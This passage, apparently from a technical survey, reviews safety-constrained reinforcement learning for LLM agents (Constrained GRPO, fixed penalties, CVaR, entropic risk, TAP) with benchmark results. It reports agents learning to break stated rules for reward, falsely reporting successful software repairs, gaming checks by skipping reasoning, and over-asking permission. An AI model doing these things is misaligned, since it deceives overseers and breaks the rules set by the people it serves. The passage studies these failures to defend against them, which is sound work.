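When PPO-Lagrangian's penalty multiplier $\lambda$ is combined with GRPO, GRPO's scoring can cancel it out. Suppose all four attempts at the household order succeed, but one also takes out a subscription. The combined rewards are 1, 1, 1 and $1 - \lambda$. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are proportional to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels.

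Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, standardise the reward and each cost separately, then combine the results:

$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i} - \bar{C}_k}{\sigma_{C_k}}.$$

Bars denote group means, each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the group, and $\lambda_R$ is the weight on the reward. In the example, the rewards are all equal and contribute nothing, but the contribution of the costs now depends on the penalty weight.

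| Attempt | Combined first, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Combined first, $\lambda = 2$ | Separate, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Separate, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clean order | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.06 | +1.15 |
| Order with subscription | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.17 | −3.46 |

When rewards and costs both vary, combining them before normalizing causes a subtler problem. The effective weight on cost $k$ becomes $\lambda_k \sigma_{C_k} / \sigma_S$, where $\sigma_{C_k}$ is the standard deviation of that cost and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the combined signal. Raising the multiplier on one cost changes $\sigma_S$, which changes the effective weight on the reward and on every other cost.

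Han's experiments confirm the problem. When the program combined the signals first, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the chat model safer. Harm averaged 10.2% over three runs, compared with 8.9% for GRPO with no limit.

Separate scoring also creates a distortion, because the same multiplier penalises a harmful attempt more when harm is unusual within its group. In a group of eight attempts, a harmful attempt has a standardised cost of 2.65 if it is the only one, but only 1 if four attempts do harm. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian exactly. A Lagrangian form of GRPO has also failed a test on rare hazards, described in the next section.

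### How well Constrained GRPO kept its limits

Girgis and colleagues ran three experiments, none of them on web tasks. In the simplest, an agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid with lava on a fifth of the squares and a battery to keep charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Scoring the signals separately let the violation rates rise towards the limits, as the designer had allowed. Combining the signals before scoring them pushed both rates close to zero early in training. This made the agent safer than required, but the multipliers were small and did not account for its behaviour.

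The driving experiment was harder. A model with 3 billion parameters planned routes through recorded traffic scenes, with 1% limits on three violations.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Combined first | Separate | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision that was the car's fault | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Stayed on the drivable area | 78.9% | 88.7% | 92.8% | 89.1% |
| Kept to the correct direction | 97.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
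| Overall driving score, out of 1 | 0.651 | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |

Constrained GRPO with separate scoring had the best overall score, while GRPO with hand-tuned fixed weights reached at most 0.623. Yet it violated all three limits on these test scenes, most clearly by leaving the drivable area 7.2% of the time. PPO-Lagrangian caused far fewer collisions and scored higher overall on a second, synthetic set of scenes, 0.536 against 0.516. The experiment therefore supports separate scoring within GRPO but does not show that GRPO is the best base for a constrained method.

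The third experiment used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, while the constraints required correct answers in the right format. With a 7-billion-parameter model, separate scoring raised correctness from 73.1% to 88.7%, close to PPO-Lagrangian's 89.1%. GRPO needs no critic, so training takes less compute.

*SafeDojo* (2026) has since adapted the approach to robots, but the outside evaluation that most resembles a web task is in medicine. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated consultations in which an agent questions a patient, orders tests and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. They used Constrained GRPO to limit wrong referral decisions and the cost of tests.

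The untrained model failed to refer 89.6% of the patients who needed a specialist. Ordinary GRPO with a single combined reward reduced this to 83.6%, and Constrained GRPO to 82.1%. The test included 201 such patients, so the two methods differ by three patients, which could easily be chance. Constrained GRPO also made more correct diagnoses, 52.2% against 48.5%, and fewer unnecessary referrals. But an agent that misses about four out of five necessary referrals is far from safe, and the result gives little reason to expect that adding a multiplier would by itself make a web agent safe.

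### When breaking a rule pays

An agent can also break rules because doing so earns it more reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built simulated workflows in which breaking the rules always offers more reward. In one, an agent completes computing jobs with help from an outside service, and its instructions limit how many calls it may make. Extra calls do more useful work, so an agent that exceeds the limit can earn more than any agent that respects it. Shen calls an attempt that does this a profitable violation.

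Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the task reward alone. Only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict between the reward and a rule, but after 128 updates the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its attempts at the outside-service task. It read the rule in every attempt, but training on the reward had taught it to ignore the rule.

Shen's remedy subtracts 1 from the reward of any attempt that breaks a rule. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this penalty never changes. The best honest attempt scores higher than the best dishonest one if the penalty exceeds the difference between their rewards. If those rewards are 0.7 and 1, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. The household example needed a larger penalty relative to the reward at stake because only 2% of direct orders led to harm.

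Shen also tested the same tasks with a restricted allowance and with a larger one.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completions, restricted allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of possible work done, restricted allowance | 67.5% | 90.8% | 68.9% |
| Share of possible work done, larger allowance | 83.4% | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Most of the extra work under the restricted allowance disappeared along with the violations, as it should have. The agent trained with the penalty still used most of the larger allowance when permitted, so it had learned more than general caution.

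The improvement also carried over to unfamiliar tasks in which the rules change partway through. For example, the owner revises the standard after a report passes its checks but before it is published. On 32 such tasks, safe completion was 53.1% after task-only training and 89.1% after training with the penalty, and both agents finished all the useful work. When an approval message introduced new requirements, safe completion rose from 27.1% to only 62.5%. Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to cheat only partly reduced the cheating.

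This is good evidence that a simple penalty can teach a small agent to respect stated rules. However, Shen's program could detect every violation exactly, and the agent worked through simulated tools. A shop's website doesn't record whether the user wanted the subscription.

### Safety training without a formal limit

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) put safety into the examples that their agent, SCOPE, imitates. SCOPE operates a desktop computer from screenshots. They first trained it on 2,199 recordings of ordinary tasks, 460 recordings in which an agent avoided a hazard and still finished the task, and 81 refusals. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only task success.

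Including the 81 refusals in imitation training raised SCOPE's rate of avoiding harm from 13.0% to 66.3% on OS-BLIND, Ding and colleagues' benchmark of tasks that start from harmless requests. The 66.3% figure overstates SCOPE's judgement, because refusals and accidental failures count as avoiding harm. Replacing the hazard recordings with more refusals kept the avoidance rate about the same but cut ordinary task success from 49.7% to 43.2%, so the agent also needed examples of carrying on safely. Later reinforcement learning raised task success by 4.5 percentage points and lowered harm avoidance by 2.0. That trade was worthwhile, but nothing in the reward would have prevented a larger loss of safety.

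*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety in the reward but divides the reward into four scores, combined with fixed weights. A checklist for each task scores whether the agent used safe tools, gave them safe inputs, replied safely and helped the user. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with the checklist reduced average risk below the 24.2% reached with a simpler rule-based reward. On a 14-billion-parameter version, the advantage was small, with an average risk of 24.8% for the checklist and 26.4% for the simpler reward. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the simpler reward broke the agent's ability to call tools, while training with the checklist preserved it.

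| Training | How harm enters | Harm, before → after | Useful work, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, in the medical test | Adjusting penalty | Necessary referrals missed: 89.6% → 82.1% | Correct diagnoses: 40.4% → 52.2% |
| Shen's penalty, restricted allowance | Fixed penalty | Attempts that broke a rule: 27.1% → 8.3% | Share of work done: 67.5% → 68.9% |
| SCOPE | Examples to imitate | Harm on OS-BLIND: 95.0% → 35.7% | Desktop tasks completed: 41.8% → 54.2% |
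| RUBAS, 8-billion-parameter model | Fixed weights | Average risk on four tests: 52.7% → 15.9% | Correct function calls: 83.7% → 79.5% |

The one method with a formal limit reduced harm the least, but the models and tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, and none of the four studies compared a multiplier with SCOPE or RUBAS on the same tasks. Still, agents can become much safer without a formal constraint, so the argument for a multiplier has to be that it lets a designer set a permitted rate of harm for training to aim for.

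### Why the final agent may break the limit

The theory behind the multiplier guarantees less than a designer might expect, because the limit may hold only as an average over many rounds. In the household example with a 1% limit and a step size of 10, the agent at first always orders directly, so its 2% harm rate raises the multiplier by 0.1 per round. After about 15 rounds, the multiplier passes 1.5 and checking becomes the better choice. Harm then drops to zero, the multiplier falls, and the agent soon goes back to ordering directly. If the policy switches fully each time, the average harm rate approaches 1%, but the agent is always following either a policy that breaks the limit or one that checks more than it needs to.

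A provider could in principle keep the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each order, but in practice it releases one model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* notes that the usual guarantees hold only on average and that a large model's parameters cannot be averaged. Large models usually change gradually, which reduces the swings, but nothing ensures that the final version is safe. The guarantees also generally assume that training finds a nearly optimal policy for each penalty weight, which nobody can establish for a large language model.

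Practical adjustments further weaken the theoretical guarantees. Chen and colleagues capped their safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and they state that the method gives no formal guarantee. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, continued violations can't increase the penalty's weight.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* goes back to a fixed penalty but charges it only on the excess of the average cost over the limit. If the reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ whenever

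$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a maximum reward of 1, keeping the excess below one percentage point requires a penalty of 100. This avoids the averaging problem but still assumes that training finds the best policy, and the paper's experiments used a moderate penalty chosen by trial. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor to Safe RLHF that replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

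The multiplier can swing during training, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a broadly recognised challenge even with a single multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, while one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious.

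One remedy is to adjust the penalty with a PID controller, a method from engineering. The ordinary update responds to how far the agent has exceeded the safety limit in total over past rounds. A PID controller also responds to the current excess and how quickly it is changing, so the penalty can start to fall before the agent becomes too cautious. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this idea with a controller that estimates and corrects for disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulated tasks. However, a more responsive controller doesn't always make the agent safer. In trials by Tomilin and colleagues, the PID version stayed within the limit in 79% of settings, compared with 96% for plain PPO-Lagrangian, though it earned slightly more reward.

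### When the cost is measured wrongly

The multiplier responds to the measured cost, so an error in measurement changes the limit that training enforces. If a scorer overstates the harm rate by an amount $b$ and the multiplier settles between zero and its cap, the true rate settles at $d - b$. Han's scorer put the chat model's refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when the true rate was 2%. With a 10% limit, even a model that never refused would have appeared to exceed the limit. The multiplier on refusals kept rising, which pushed the model to answer more requests and worked against the limit on harm.

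Han corrected the scorer using about 200 labelled answers for each question it judged. With separate scoring, average harm over three runs then fell from 7.6% to 4.8%, and the model refused 4% of harmless test requests. Instructing the model to decline harmful requests, without any training, resulted in 5.0% harm but made it refuse 25% of the harmless requests.

Missed subscriptions make the agent look safer than it is. If the household program detects only half of the unwanted subscriptions, an agent measured at the 0.2% limit actually signs up for them in 0.4% of orders. If the program instead wrongly flags 1% of clean orders, the measured rate will stay above the limit as long as the agent orders normally. The penalty would keep rising, and the agent could lower the count only by placing fewer orders.

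Scorers can also respond to the wrong features. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found that Safe RLHF's cost model often reacted to alarming words. For example, one answer told a novelist to call a locksmith, and the cost model rated it unsafe. The cost model marked 94 of 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF as safe, while human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. Used with a multiplier, such a scorer would train a web agent to avoid alarming words in its messages, whether or not its actions did harm.

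Training reinforces any behaviour that lowers the measured cost or raises the measured reward. In another of Shen's workflows, agents learned to report successful software repairs while the actual repair work declined. Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 from the reward when a model leaves its reasoning empty, because it could otherwise pass the safety checks by skipping the reasoning. For the household agent, comparing the practice shop's database before and after each order is harder to game than having another model judge the agent's report. But if the comparison checks only for entries labelled "subscription", the agent can still learn to accept a paid "membership".

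## Training against rare but severe losses

The multiplier in constrained training responds to an average, and a rare loss barely moves an average even when it is enormous. Suppose a severe loss of size $C_{\text{tail}}$ occurs in a small share $\epsilon$ of episodes and the rest cost almost nothing. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, approximate the average cost as

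$$\mathbb{E}[C] \approx \epsilon\, C_{\text{tail}}.$$

The two agents compared earlier have the same average loss, although one loses €2 in every task and the other loses €2,000 in one task per 1,000. Pan and colleagues address this with a budget for extreme risks that applies while the agent runs. Training can also account for such losses by optimising a measure that gives them more weight than an average does. The two main candidates are conditional value at risk (CVaR) and entropic risk.

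### The worst 10% of tasks

CVaR, the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes, differs between the two agents. For $\alpha = 10\%$ and 1,000 tasks, it is the average loss over the worst 100 tasks. This is €2 for the steady agent and €20 for the agent with the rare disaster, which loses €2,000 on one of those tasks and nothing on the other 99.

Training programs rarely compute CVaR by sorting episodes in this way. They use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, and that *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. With $L$ for the loss,

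$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, L-\eta)\big]\right\}.$$

$\eta$ is a trial threshold, and the formula adds it to a penalty for losses above it. For the steady agent, the best threshold is €2, and no loss exceeds it, so the result is $2 + 0 = 2$. For the other agent, the best threshold is zero, and the result is $0 + 2/0.1 = 20$. The formula is convenient because the program can adjust $\eta$ and the policy together.

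The answer depends heavily on the share the designer chooses.

| Share of tasks counted | €2 in every task | €2,000 in one task per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (the average) | €2 | €2 |
| Worst 10% | €2 | €20 |
| Worst 1% | €2 | €200 |
| Worst 0.1% | €2 | €2,000 |

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) limits CVaR, whereas a CMDP would limit the average cost. The agent with the rare disaster would pass a CVaR limit of €25 for the worst 10% of tasks but fail the same limit for the worst 1%. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* adds CVaR to a Lagrangian model built for web agents. It uses a share between the worst 5% and 20% of tasks, which may be too broad for such a rare loss.

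A designer can avoid choosing a share by limiting the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) criticises Safe RLHF for limiting only the expected cost. For every cost threshold, it requires the trained model to exceed that threshold no more often than a reference model does. This test is so demanding that neither of the two agents would pass it with the other as the reference, since one loses more than €1 far more often and only the other ever loses more than €100.

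### Too few disasters to learn from

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) showed how to train on conditional value at risk (CVaR) using sampled episodes, and used the method to train a Tetris controller. The method learns from only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes in each batch, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a batch of 1,000, it uses the worst 100. If a disaster occurs on average once per 1,000 tasks, about 37% of these batches contain none, and the agent appears safe in them.

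This problem is hard to avoid. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) calls controlling the tail fundamentally difficult, because the events that determine CVaR are observed least often. Researchers have tried at least three ways around the problem.

One way to train against rare failures is to produce more bad episodes on purpose. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second sampler to find low-scoring outputs, so that the main model gets more updates about rare failures. Raising the share of hazardous episodes on a practice site serves the same purpose.

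Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller losses. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, which estimates the far tail of a distribution from less extreme observations. This could work for overcharges, where many €20 errors can help estimate the chance of a €200 one. It offers little help with a leaked address, because there are no smaller leaks to extrapolate from.

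*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that estimates based on CVaR, or on a simple count of breaches, break down when breaches are rare. It uses the mean and variance of the cost instead, through Cantelli's inequality:

$$P(C \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}.$$

The estimate is steadier but can be very pessimistic. The agent with the rare disaster has a mean loss of €2 and a standard deviation of about €63. From these figures, the inequality guarantees only that the agent loses €100 or more in at most 29% of tasks, although the true figure is 0.1%. The variance is also hard to estimate from a batch that contains no disaster. The stability claimed for the method applies to problems where costs are frequent.

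### Entropic risk and the price of a check

Entropic risk takes every episode into account but lets the weight of a loss grow exponentially with its size:

$$\rho_\kappa(L) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa L}\big], \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

The result is the certain loss that a user with risk aversion $\kappa$ would find as bad as the gamble. For the steady agent, it is €2 for any $\kappa$. For the other agent, it is €6.37 per task if $\kappa$ is 0.001 per euro and €1,309 if $\kappa$ is 0.01. This measure needs no cutoff, but the designer has to choose $\kappa$, and few users could say what theirs is.

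Dong and colleagues use entropic risk to explain why agents skip precautions. Suppose again that an agent can act directly or check first. Acting directly earns the full reward, except in the 10% of episodes where a hidden hazard causes a disaster that loses 1.5 points. Checking first always avoids the disaster but loses 0.3 points every time.

Acting directly loses $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$ points on average, which is half the price of the check, so training on the average reward teaches the agent to skip it. With a risk aversion of 2, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of

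$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{2 \times 1.5}\right) \approx 0.53,$$

so a user with this attitude to risk would gladly pay 0.3 to avoid it.

The two measures disagree only when harm is uncertain. If acting directly always caused the disaster, both would put the loss at 1.5 and recommend the check. This helps explain why Shen's fixed penalty worked so well in the profitable-violation tasks. In those tasks, exceeding the allowance always broke the rule, so the penalty followed every bad choice.

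### How TAP changes the update

TAP, which stands for tail-aware post-training, builds entropic risk into GRPO. Each update has four steps:

1. Run a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and standardise their rewards as GRPO does, which gives attempt $i$ the value $z_i$.
2. Give each attempt a weight that grows exponentially as its reward falls: $w_i = e^{\beta z_i} / \sum_j e^{\beta z_j}$, with $\beta = -2$.
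3. Turn the weight into a score: $A_i = 1 - G\,w_i$.
4. Make the actions in each attempt more or less likely according to that score.

Consider eight attempts at the household order, seven with the same good result and one that does harm.

| Attempt | GRPO's score ($z_i$) | TAP's weight | TAP's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful one | −2.65 | 98.4% | −6.87 |
| Each of the others | +0.38 | 0.2% | +0.98 |

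The harmful attempt gets nearly all of the weight, but that alone changes little. Under both TAP and GRPO, its score is seven times as large as each of the others and has the opposite sign. TAP's update has the same direction as GRPO's but is 2.6 times as large. Dong and colleagues prove that the directions match whenever rewards have only two levels.

The methods give different results when the agent checks first in some attempts. Suppose the agent acts directly and succeeds in five attempts, checks first and succeeds in two, and acts directly and does harm in one. The scores below use the rewards from the earlier example. The middle column shows the scores when the harmful attempt's negative reward is multiplied by eight.

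| Attempt | Reward | GRPO | GRPO, penalty × 8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, successful (5) | 1.0 | +0.54 | +0.43 | +0.98 |
| Checked first (2) | 0.7 | −0.08 | +0.25 | +0.94 |
| Direct, harmful (1) | −0.5 | −2.55 | −2.64 | −6.81 |
| Average of the six direct attempts | 0.75 | +0.03 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

GRPO makes checking slightly less likely because the checks earned less than the average attempt. TAP makes checking more likely because the disaster pulls the combined score for acting directly well below zero, while the checks score almost as well as the direct attempts that happened to succeed.

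Standardising the rewards first keeps this effect from fading. As training proceeds, attempts at the same task grow more alike and their rewards move closer together. With raw rewards, a gap of 1.5 points gives the worse attempt about 20 times the weight of the better one, but a gap of 0.15 gives it only 1.35 times. When Dong and colleagues left out the standardisation, two of their three models ended up more harmful than before training.

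After this step, however, a single loss in a group with seven equal successes scores −2.65 whether it was €20 or €2,000. TAP's risk aversion is relative to the spread of rewards in each group, so it no longer reflects how much a user would mind losing a particular sum.

TAP also depends on disasters occurring within the group. When six attempts act directly and two check, and nothing goes wrong, the two that check rank lowest. GRPO gives each of them a score of −1.7, and TAP gives each −2.9. With a hazard in 10% of episodes, 53% of such groups of eight would contain no harm, and TAP's stronger penalty on checking in those groups would outweigh what the agent learns from the rest. In groups of 32, the size Dong and colleagues used, only 8% would contain no harm with the same mix of attempts. If one checkout in 1,000 contains a trap, even groups of 32 would nearly always contain no harm, so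 a designer would have to make the trap more common in training.

### Why a larger penalty barely helps

A designer who sees an agent skipping checks might simply make harm more expensive. GRPO's standardisation blunts this, much as it cancelled the multiplier when reward and cost were combined first. If one attempt in a group of $G$ does harm and its penalty grows without bound, its score approaches

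$$-\sqrt{G-1},$$

or −2.65 in a group of eight.

In the mixed group above, the eightfold penalty shifts training slightly towards checking because it brings the scores of the harmless attempts closer together. But a successful shortcut still scores higher than a check, and a group without harm has no penalty to multiply, so its checks still score −1.7.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on SafeTask, the benchmark they built for TAP. After ordinary GRPO training, their three models did harm in 99.0% to 99.7% of hazardous episodes. Multiplying every negative reward by eight reduced this to 94.3% to 95.9%. The agents did not check more often, even where violations fell.

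### Results on three benchmarks

SafeTask has 1,295 tasks in 64 business domains, 918 for training and 377 for testing. Every request is harmless, but in 12.4% of episodes a hidden hazard makes the quick way of carrying it out destructive. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete three old pricing tables. Usually nothing depends on them. In the hazardous version, a nightly job still uses the tables, and they hold the only copy of 1,126 prices that managers entered by hand. The agent can delete the tables in one call, or first call a tool that reports what depends on them.

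CAPE-Bench, which other researchers created, consists of pairs of tasks that differ in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file. That fact determines whether the requested action breaks a rule. Dong and colleagues set the hazard rate at 10% and trained the same three open models on both benchmarks. They compared TAP with GRPO and with Lagrangian GRPO, their name for the method of Girgis and colleagues. The figures below are the shares of hazardous episodes in which the agent did harm.

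| Benchmark and model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Lagrangian GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 27.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 25.4% |

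GRPO made every model more dangerous, while TAP made every model safer than it had been before training, without making its agents give up on tasks. In five of the six rows, the TAP agents' completion rate on hazard-free tasks was either higher than that of GRPO's agents or at most about five percentage points lower. The exception was OLMo on CAPE-Bench, where TAP's agent completed 74.6% of these tasks and GRPO's completed 84.6%.

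The third test comes closest to the household agent's work. τ-bench simulates a shop's customer service. Dong and colleagues added a tool for confirming a change with the customer, who has changed their mind in 10% of episodes. Qwen went ahead against the customer's wishes in 51.2% of those episodes before training, 55.2% after GRPO and 3.1% after TAP. It also completed more tasks after TAP, but still only 20.0% of them.

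These are large improvements, but the trained agents are still not safe, since they did harm in 57% to 82% of SafeTask's hazardous episodes. In the pricing task, the TAP-trained Qwen destroyed the prices in all three hazardous test episodes, just as the untrained model had. For OLMo on SafeTask, an instruction to check before changing or deleting data did slightly better than TAP without any training, with harm in 80.0% of hazardous episodes. On CAPE-Bench, the same instruction made all three models slightly worse.

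Qwen reached its perfect score on CAPE-Bench by asking for permission in almost every episode, although nine in ten episodes would have been harmless in real use. In a simulator the answer comes back at once, but a person would have to read each question. The test set was also small, with 32 task pairs from four templates. Dong and colleagues kept only templates on which the untrained model already took the careful route at least occasionally, so the result is weak evidence about hazards that an agent never checks for.

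TAP may also have side effects. It left general instruction following almost unchanged, but Gemma became worse at identifying requests that none of its tools suited, with accuracy on one set of these requests falling from 50.8% to 37.5%. For a web agent, acting when it should do nothing can itself be hazardous.

### A shortcut that pays by design

GRPO failed partly because of how Dong and colleagues built the tests. They kept a SafeTask task only if acting directly scored 0.03 to 0.30 points higher on average than the best safe course. On the other two benchmarks, they set the penalty for a check so that the shortcut led by 0.10 points. Most SafeTask requests also ended with the instruction to "do it with as few tool calls as possible". GRPO maximises average reward, so learning the shortcut was consistent with its objective.

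The benchmarks therefore show that the problem can occur and that TAP responds to it, but not how often real tasks have this structure. A designer who controls the reward could also deduct fewer points for checks, until the careful route earned more on average as well. In the worked example, any deduction below 0.15 points would be enough.

It is also unclear how much caution users want. Dong and colleagues describe $\beta$ as the user's own risk aversion, but they used −2 throughout and did not ask any users. Their small experiment with real investment returns suggests that this value can be very cautious. Given a choice between cash, US Treasury bills and the stock market, TAP chose Treasury bills almost every time and earned 3.3% a year, while GRPO chose stocks and earned 12.2%. Stocks lost an average of 14.4% in their worst 25% of years, so some people would prefer TAP's choice, but many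 long-term savers would not. In a farming problem where one planting date was best both on average and in bad years, TAP and GRPO both chose that date.

The method's developers produced all of this evidence, using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that called simulated tools. None of the models had to read a web page. Every result comes from a single training run, except for TAP with Qwen on SafeTask, which had three.

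### What the comparison means for constrained training

Dong and colleagues present Lagrangian GRPO as the standard way to keep a policy within a safety budget and report that it performed similarly to plain GRPO, but their table shows better results than that. On CAPE-Bench, it cut harm from 98.6% to 67.6% for Gemma and from 86.1% to 71.5% for OLMo. It did worse than plain GRPO only with Qwen.

More importantly, neither the paper nor its appendix gives the harm limit, the multiplier's starting value or its learning rate, so readers can't tell whether the constraint failed or never took effect. The harm figures cover only hazardous episodes. If the limit applied to all episodes, with 10% of them hazardous, the relevant harm rates for Qwen on CAPE-Bench were 3.1% before training and 9.1% after Lagrangian GRPO. The result would mean quite different things under three possible limits.

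| Limit on harm, all episodes | Before training (3.1%) | After training (9.1%) | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Kept | Kept | No policy could have broken the limit, so it had no effect |
| 5% | Kept | Broken | The multiplier had no reason to rise until training had already made the agent worse |
| 1% | Broken | Broken | The multiplier was too weak or too slow, or the method failed |

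Training lasted 20 steps on CAPE-Bench and 40 on SafeTask, which may have been too short even with the 1% limits that Girgis and colleagues used for their grid and driving tasks. Their driving model needed about 1,000 training steps to respond fully to one multiplier, and another multiplier rose sharply only at around 2,500 steps.

Larger penalties can still help under Constrained GRPO, because it standardises rewards and costs separately and applies the multiplier afterwards. If reward and cost have equal weight, each check scores +0.15 in the mixed group of eight and −0.87 in the group without harm. If the cost has 90% of the weight, the scores are +0.33 and −0.17. The agent can therefore learn to check if the multiplier is high enough, but the multiplier has to rise to that level first. In the grid experiment, Girgis and colleagues updated the parameters behind these weights at a rate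 of 0.01 per step. At that rate, moving from equal weights to 90% would take at least 100 steps.

One experiment from another field even reversed the ranking. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) trained agents to defend a simulated computer network. Agents trained with CVaR, which emphasises the worst episodes, had catastrophes in 9.0% of test episodes, compared with 1.0% to 3.5% for three versions trained on the average reward. A version with a Lagrangian limit had no catastrophes but earned much lower rewards, including in its worst 10% of episodes.

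The TAP results are good evidence against training an agent on average reward alone, but weak evidence against constraints. A limit on average loss works well for a harm that either happens or doesn't. CVaR and entropic risk help most when losses vary in size.

An average limit can't make an agent more careful about a hazard so rare that the limit already holds. The household agent's limit is two unwanted subscriptions per 1,000 orders. If 2% of checkouts hide a subscription, the agent can fall for one trap in ten without exceeding the limit. If only 0.2% do, it can fall for every one, and the multiplier will stay at zero. On a practice site, where the designer knows which checkouts contain the trap, a separate limit on harm in those episodes would keep training the agent to avoid it.

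## Training the agent to stay within time, call and money budgets

An agent can order detergent without signing up for unwanted subscriptions, but not without using some time, model computation and perhaps paid services. Designers therefore give each episode a budget and train the agent to finish within it. This works fairly well in simulated tasks, although some of the steps that are easiest to skip are ones that protect the user.

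### What an episode uses up

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Some outside tools also charge for every call. The user waits while the model runs, the tools respond and the browser loads pages.

The token bill grows faster than the number of steps. As Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, point out, the result of each tool call stays in the text that the model reads before its next action, so the model processes it again at every later step. If each page adds $p$ tokens and the agent keeps them all, the page content it processes over $n$ steps comes to

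$$p\,(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = \frac{p\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

If the model processes the current page and all earlier pages at every step, at 3,000 tokens per page, a 20-step task uses 630,000 tokens and a 40-step task uses 2.46 million, nearly four times as many. Agent programs can drop old pages, and providers often charge less for text the model has just processed, so actual bills rise less steeply.

A length limit on a single answer is easier to keep than a budget for a web task, because the model writes every token itself and can finish early. A web agent has to spread one budget over many steps without knowing how many it will need, and the most important steps often come last. If the household agent has 25 steps and uses 20 to compare detergents, it can't complete a checkout that takes eight. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same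 danger with paid tools, where each call can look reasonable while early spending leaves too little for the rest of the task.

### Showing the budget and rewarding thrift

Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, tested whether training can teach an agent to ration its use of a limited resource. They used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which the agent runs errands by writing short programs. The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent saw the remaining amount after every step. Each agent managed one resource, either steps, tokens or calls to the apps, and practised with six different budgets. For the larger model, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

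Showing the agents their budget was not enough to keep them within it. Within a 36-step limit, the untrained larger model solved 37% of tasks and the smaller one 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model exceeded its budget in more than half of its episodes. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets because doing so did not affect their reward.

The researchers then compared ten rewards that depended on the budget. The table shows eight of them for four attempts with a 20-step budget. The two rewards with a learned penalty weight are calculated on the assumption that the weight has reached 0.3.

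| Treatment of overspending | Success in 16 steps | Success in 30 steps | Failure in 16 steps | Failure in 30 steps | Average gap to the best agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the attempt at step 20 | 1 | 0 (stopped) | 0 | 0 (stopped) | 7.56 |
| Give no reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Give a reward of −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
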